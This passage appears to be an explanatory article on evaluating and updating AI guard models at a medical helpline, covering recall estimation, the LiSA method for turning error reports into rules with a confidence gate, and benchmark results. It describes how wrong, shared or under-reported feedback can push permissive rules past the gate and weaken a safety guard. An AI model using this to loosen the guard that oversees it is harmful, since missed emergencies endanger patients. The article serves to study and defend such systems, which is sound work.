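The helpline could then claim that about half of the guard model's flags are correct, with a 95% interval of 37% to 63%. It could also claim that the guard model catches about 89% of the emergencies that at least one of the two models flags, with an interval of roughly 80% to 95%.

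It could not claim that the guard model catches 89% of all emergencies. In this example, the last group contains another 100 emergencies, so the true recall is 80%. Finding no emergencies in 50 labelled messages from that group only shows that fewer than 6% of the group are emergencies, which could still be more than 5,000 messages. To show that the group contains fewer than 200 emergencies, the clinicians would have to label about 1,450 of its messages without finding any.

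The 50 labels in the last group are still useful because they could reveal a large failure, such as a common type of voice message that neither model classifies correctly. If one of those 50 messages is an emergency, it counts as 1,940 emergencies in the estimate, and the estimated recall drops to about 28%. The helpline should investigate that case and label more messages like it, but it shouldn't take the 28% literally.

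Based on this test, the helpline could reasonably start using the chatbot with nurses reading some of its conversations, but it couldn't justify promising that the chatbot misses fewer than 5% of emergencies.

### Turning reported errors into rules

After launch, users and nurses will report some of the system's mistakes, and these reports are a source of new labels. LiSA, the method that Kim and colleagues developed, uses them to improve a guard model without retraining it:

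1. During the day, the guard model decides whether to allow or refuse each request, and users report errors.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each with a recommended verdict. Software merges rules that are nearly the same.
3. Software groups the reported cases by meaning. If a group contains both verdicts, it writes narrow rules that name the details on which the two sides differ.
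4. From the next day, each new request goes to the guard model together with similar past cases and up to two broad and two narrow rules. A broad rule is included only if enough evidence supports it. If no rules qualify, the guard model decides as it did before.

One broad rule allowed people in confidential roles to share general or public information. Two narrow rules covered whether to tell someone that a man named Ben had attended a lecture. Sharing this was appropriate if the event was something like an interfaith dialogue, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.

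The narrow rules exist because a broad rule gives the same verdict for every case it covers. If a share η of those cases should be refused, even the best single verdict is wrong on a share equal to the smaller of η and 1 − η. Narrow rules can therefore help most where the cases are common and their correct verdicts are evenly split, and they add nothing where every case should get the same verdict.

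### The confidence gate

A rule that has been right once and never wrong has a perfect record, but one case is little evidence. LiSA therefore starts by treating every possible accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s confirmations and c contradictions, the rule's true accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The rule's score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that its true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. Without contradictions, the score is

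0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule's score is 0.22 after one confirmation, 0.61 after five and 0.87 after twenty. The default threshold is 0.55. Four confirmations give a score just under that, so a rule needs five, or about seven if there is one contradiction.

The gate is fairly lenient, because a rule that passes may be only slightly better than a coin toss. The initial counts also make it easier to pass than it seems. When LiSA derives a rule from a day's reports, it counts every report from that day with the same correct verdict as a confirmation, even if the report concerns something else. If eight reports on one day all correct verdicts that were too strict, each permissive rule written that evening starts with eight confirmations and passes at once. A helpline that uses this method should count only the reports that a rule covers.

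### How well LiSA worked

Kim and colleagues simulated deployments with three sets of test cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern whether sharing personal information is appropriate, and AgentHarm concerns harmful requests to AI agents. The guard model judged 50 cases a day for ten days on each of the two privacy tests, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. After each day, LiSA received the correct verdict for every case the model had got wrong. The researchers then measured F1 on separate cases, averaging the scores for "allow" and "refuse".

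The table shows the final results with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard model, averaged over the three tests and five runs. The researchers simulated wrong reports by reversing the verdict in a random share of all reports.

| | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Checklist from past errors (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
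| Broad rules only (based on ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules apply each report to many new cases, which helps if the report is correct and does harm if it is wrong. Broad rules did much better than looking up similar cases when the reports were clean. With 20% wrong reports, they did slightly worse than lookup, while LiSA kept most of its gain. LiSA also did better than the other methods when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the guard model.

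With clean reports, removing LiSA's narrow rules lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the gate instead lowered F1 only to 0.959, but nearly doubled the variation between runs. When 20% of reports were wrong, removing the gate had a much larger effect, lowering F1 from 0.917 to 0.854. A gate based on a rule's simple accuracy, which is perfect after one confirmation out of one, reached 0.883.

The model that writes the rules also affects performance. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite for this step reduced F1 from 0.962 to 0.915 with the same guard model.

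The guard model judged 500 cases in each privacy test and started with an F1 of about 0.82, so LiSA probably made these large gains from fewer than 100 corrections per test. This is good evidence that tens of labels can improve a boundary when they correct the system's own mistakes. But the simulation could supply those corrections only because it already had the correct verdict for all 500 cases.

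Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to one another or wrong in systematic ways. Randomly reversing 20% of verdicts doesn't test for these problems. If five users share a misunderstanding, their reports can cause a wrong rule to pass the gate. All the tests were also in English and lasted at most ten days, so they don't show whether the rules would remain consistent after a year of reports in several languages.

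### Errors nobody reports

Real reports come only from errors that someone notices. At the helpline, nurses see every false alarm because the guard model sends them the messages it flags. If it misses an emergency, the chatbot answers the woman, and she may not know that a nurse should have seen her message.

Suppose the nurses report half of the month's 800 false alarms, and one in twenty of the 200 missed emergencies comes to light. The helpline would receive 400 reports that the system was too strict and 10 that it was too lax. Nearly all the new rules would let more messages through. A rule that light bleeding can wait would quickly accumulate confirmations, while most of the cases that contradict it would go unreported.

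Dobi and colleagues explain that many harms on social networks are also under-reported, partly because some users don't report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

LiSA can apply a stricter threshold to permissive rules. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, a permissive rule would need 28 confirmations and no contradictions. But Kim and colleagues could not properly test separate thresholds in their short simulations, and a stricter threshold doesn't help much if contradicting cases never arrive.

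The helpline therefore has to look for missed emergencies itself. If the clinicians label 50 messages a month that only the second model flagged, they can expect to find three or four emergencies that the guard model missed. They should first use these labels to estimate how well the current system works, then add the missed emergencies to the reports. They should also check a few randomly chosen messages that neither model flagged.

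An audit of fifty labels can find errors, but it would be too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the miss rate for emergencies within a month. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in each of three policy areas to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

The helpline can check for some new errors without more labels by running each updated version on its old labelled cases. If a verdict changes from right to wrong, the latest rules are the likely cause. Tian and colleagues link each label to a version of the policy, which makes it possible to tell such an error from an intended change. LiSA writes its rules in plain language and adds at most three broad ones a day, so a clinician could also read each permissive rule before it takes effect.
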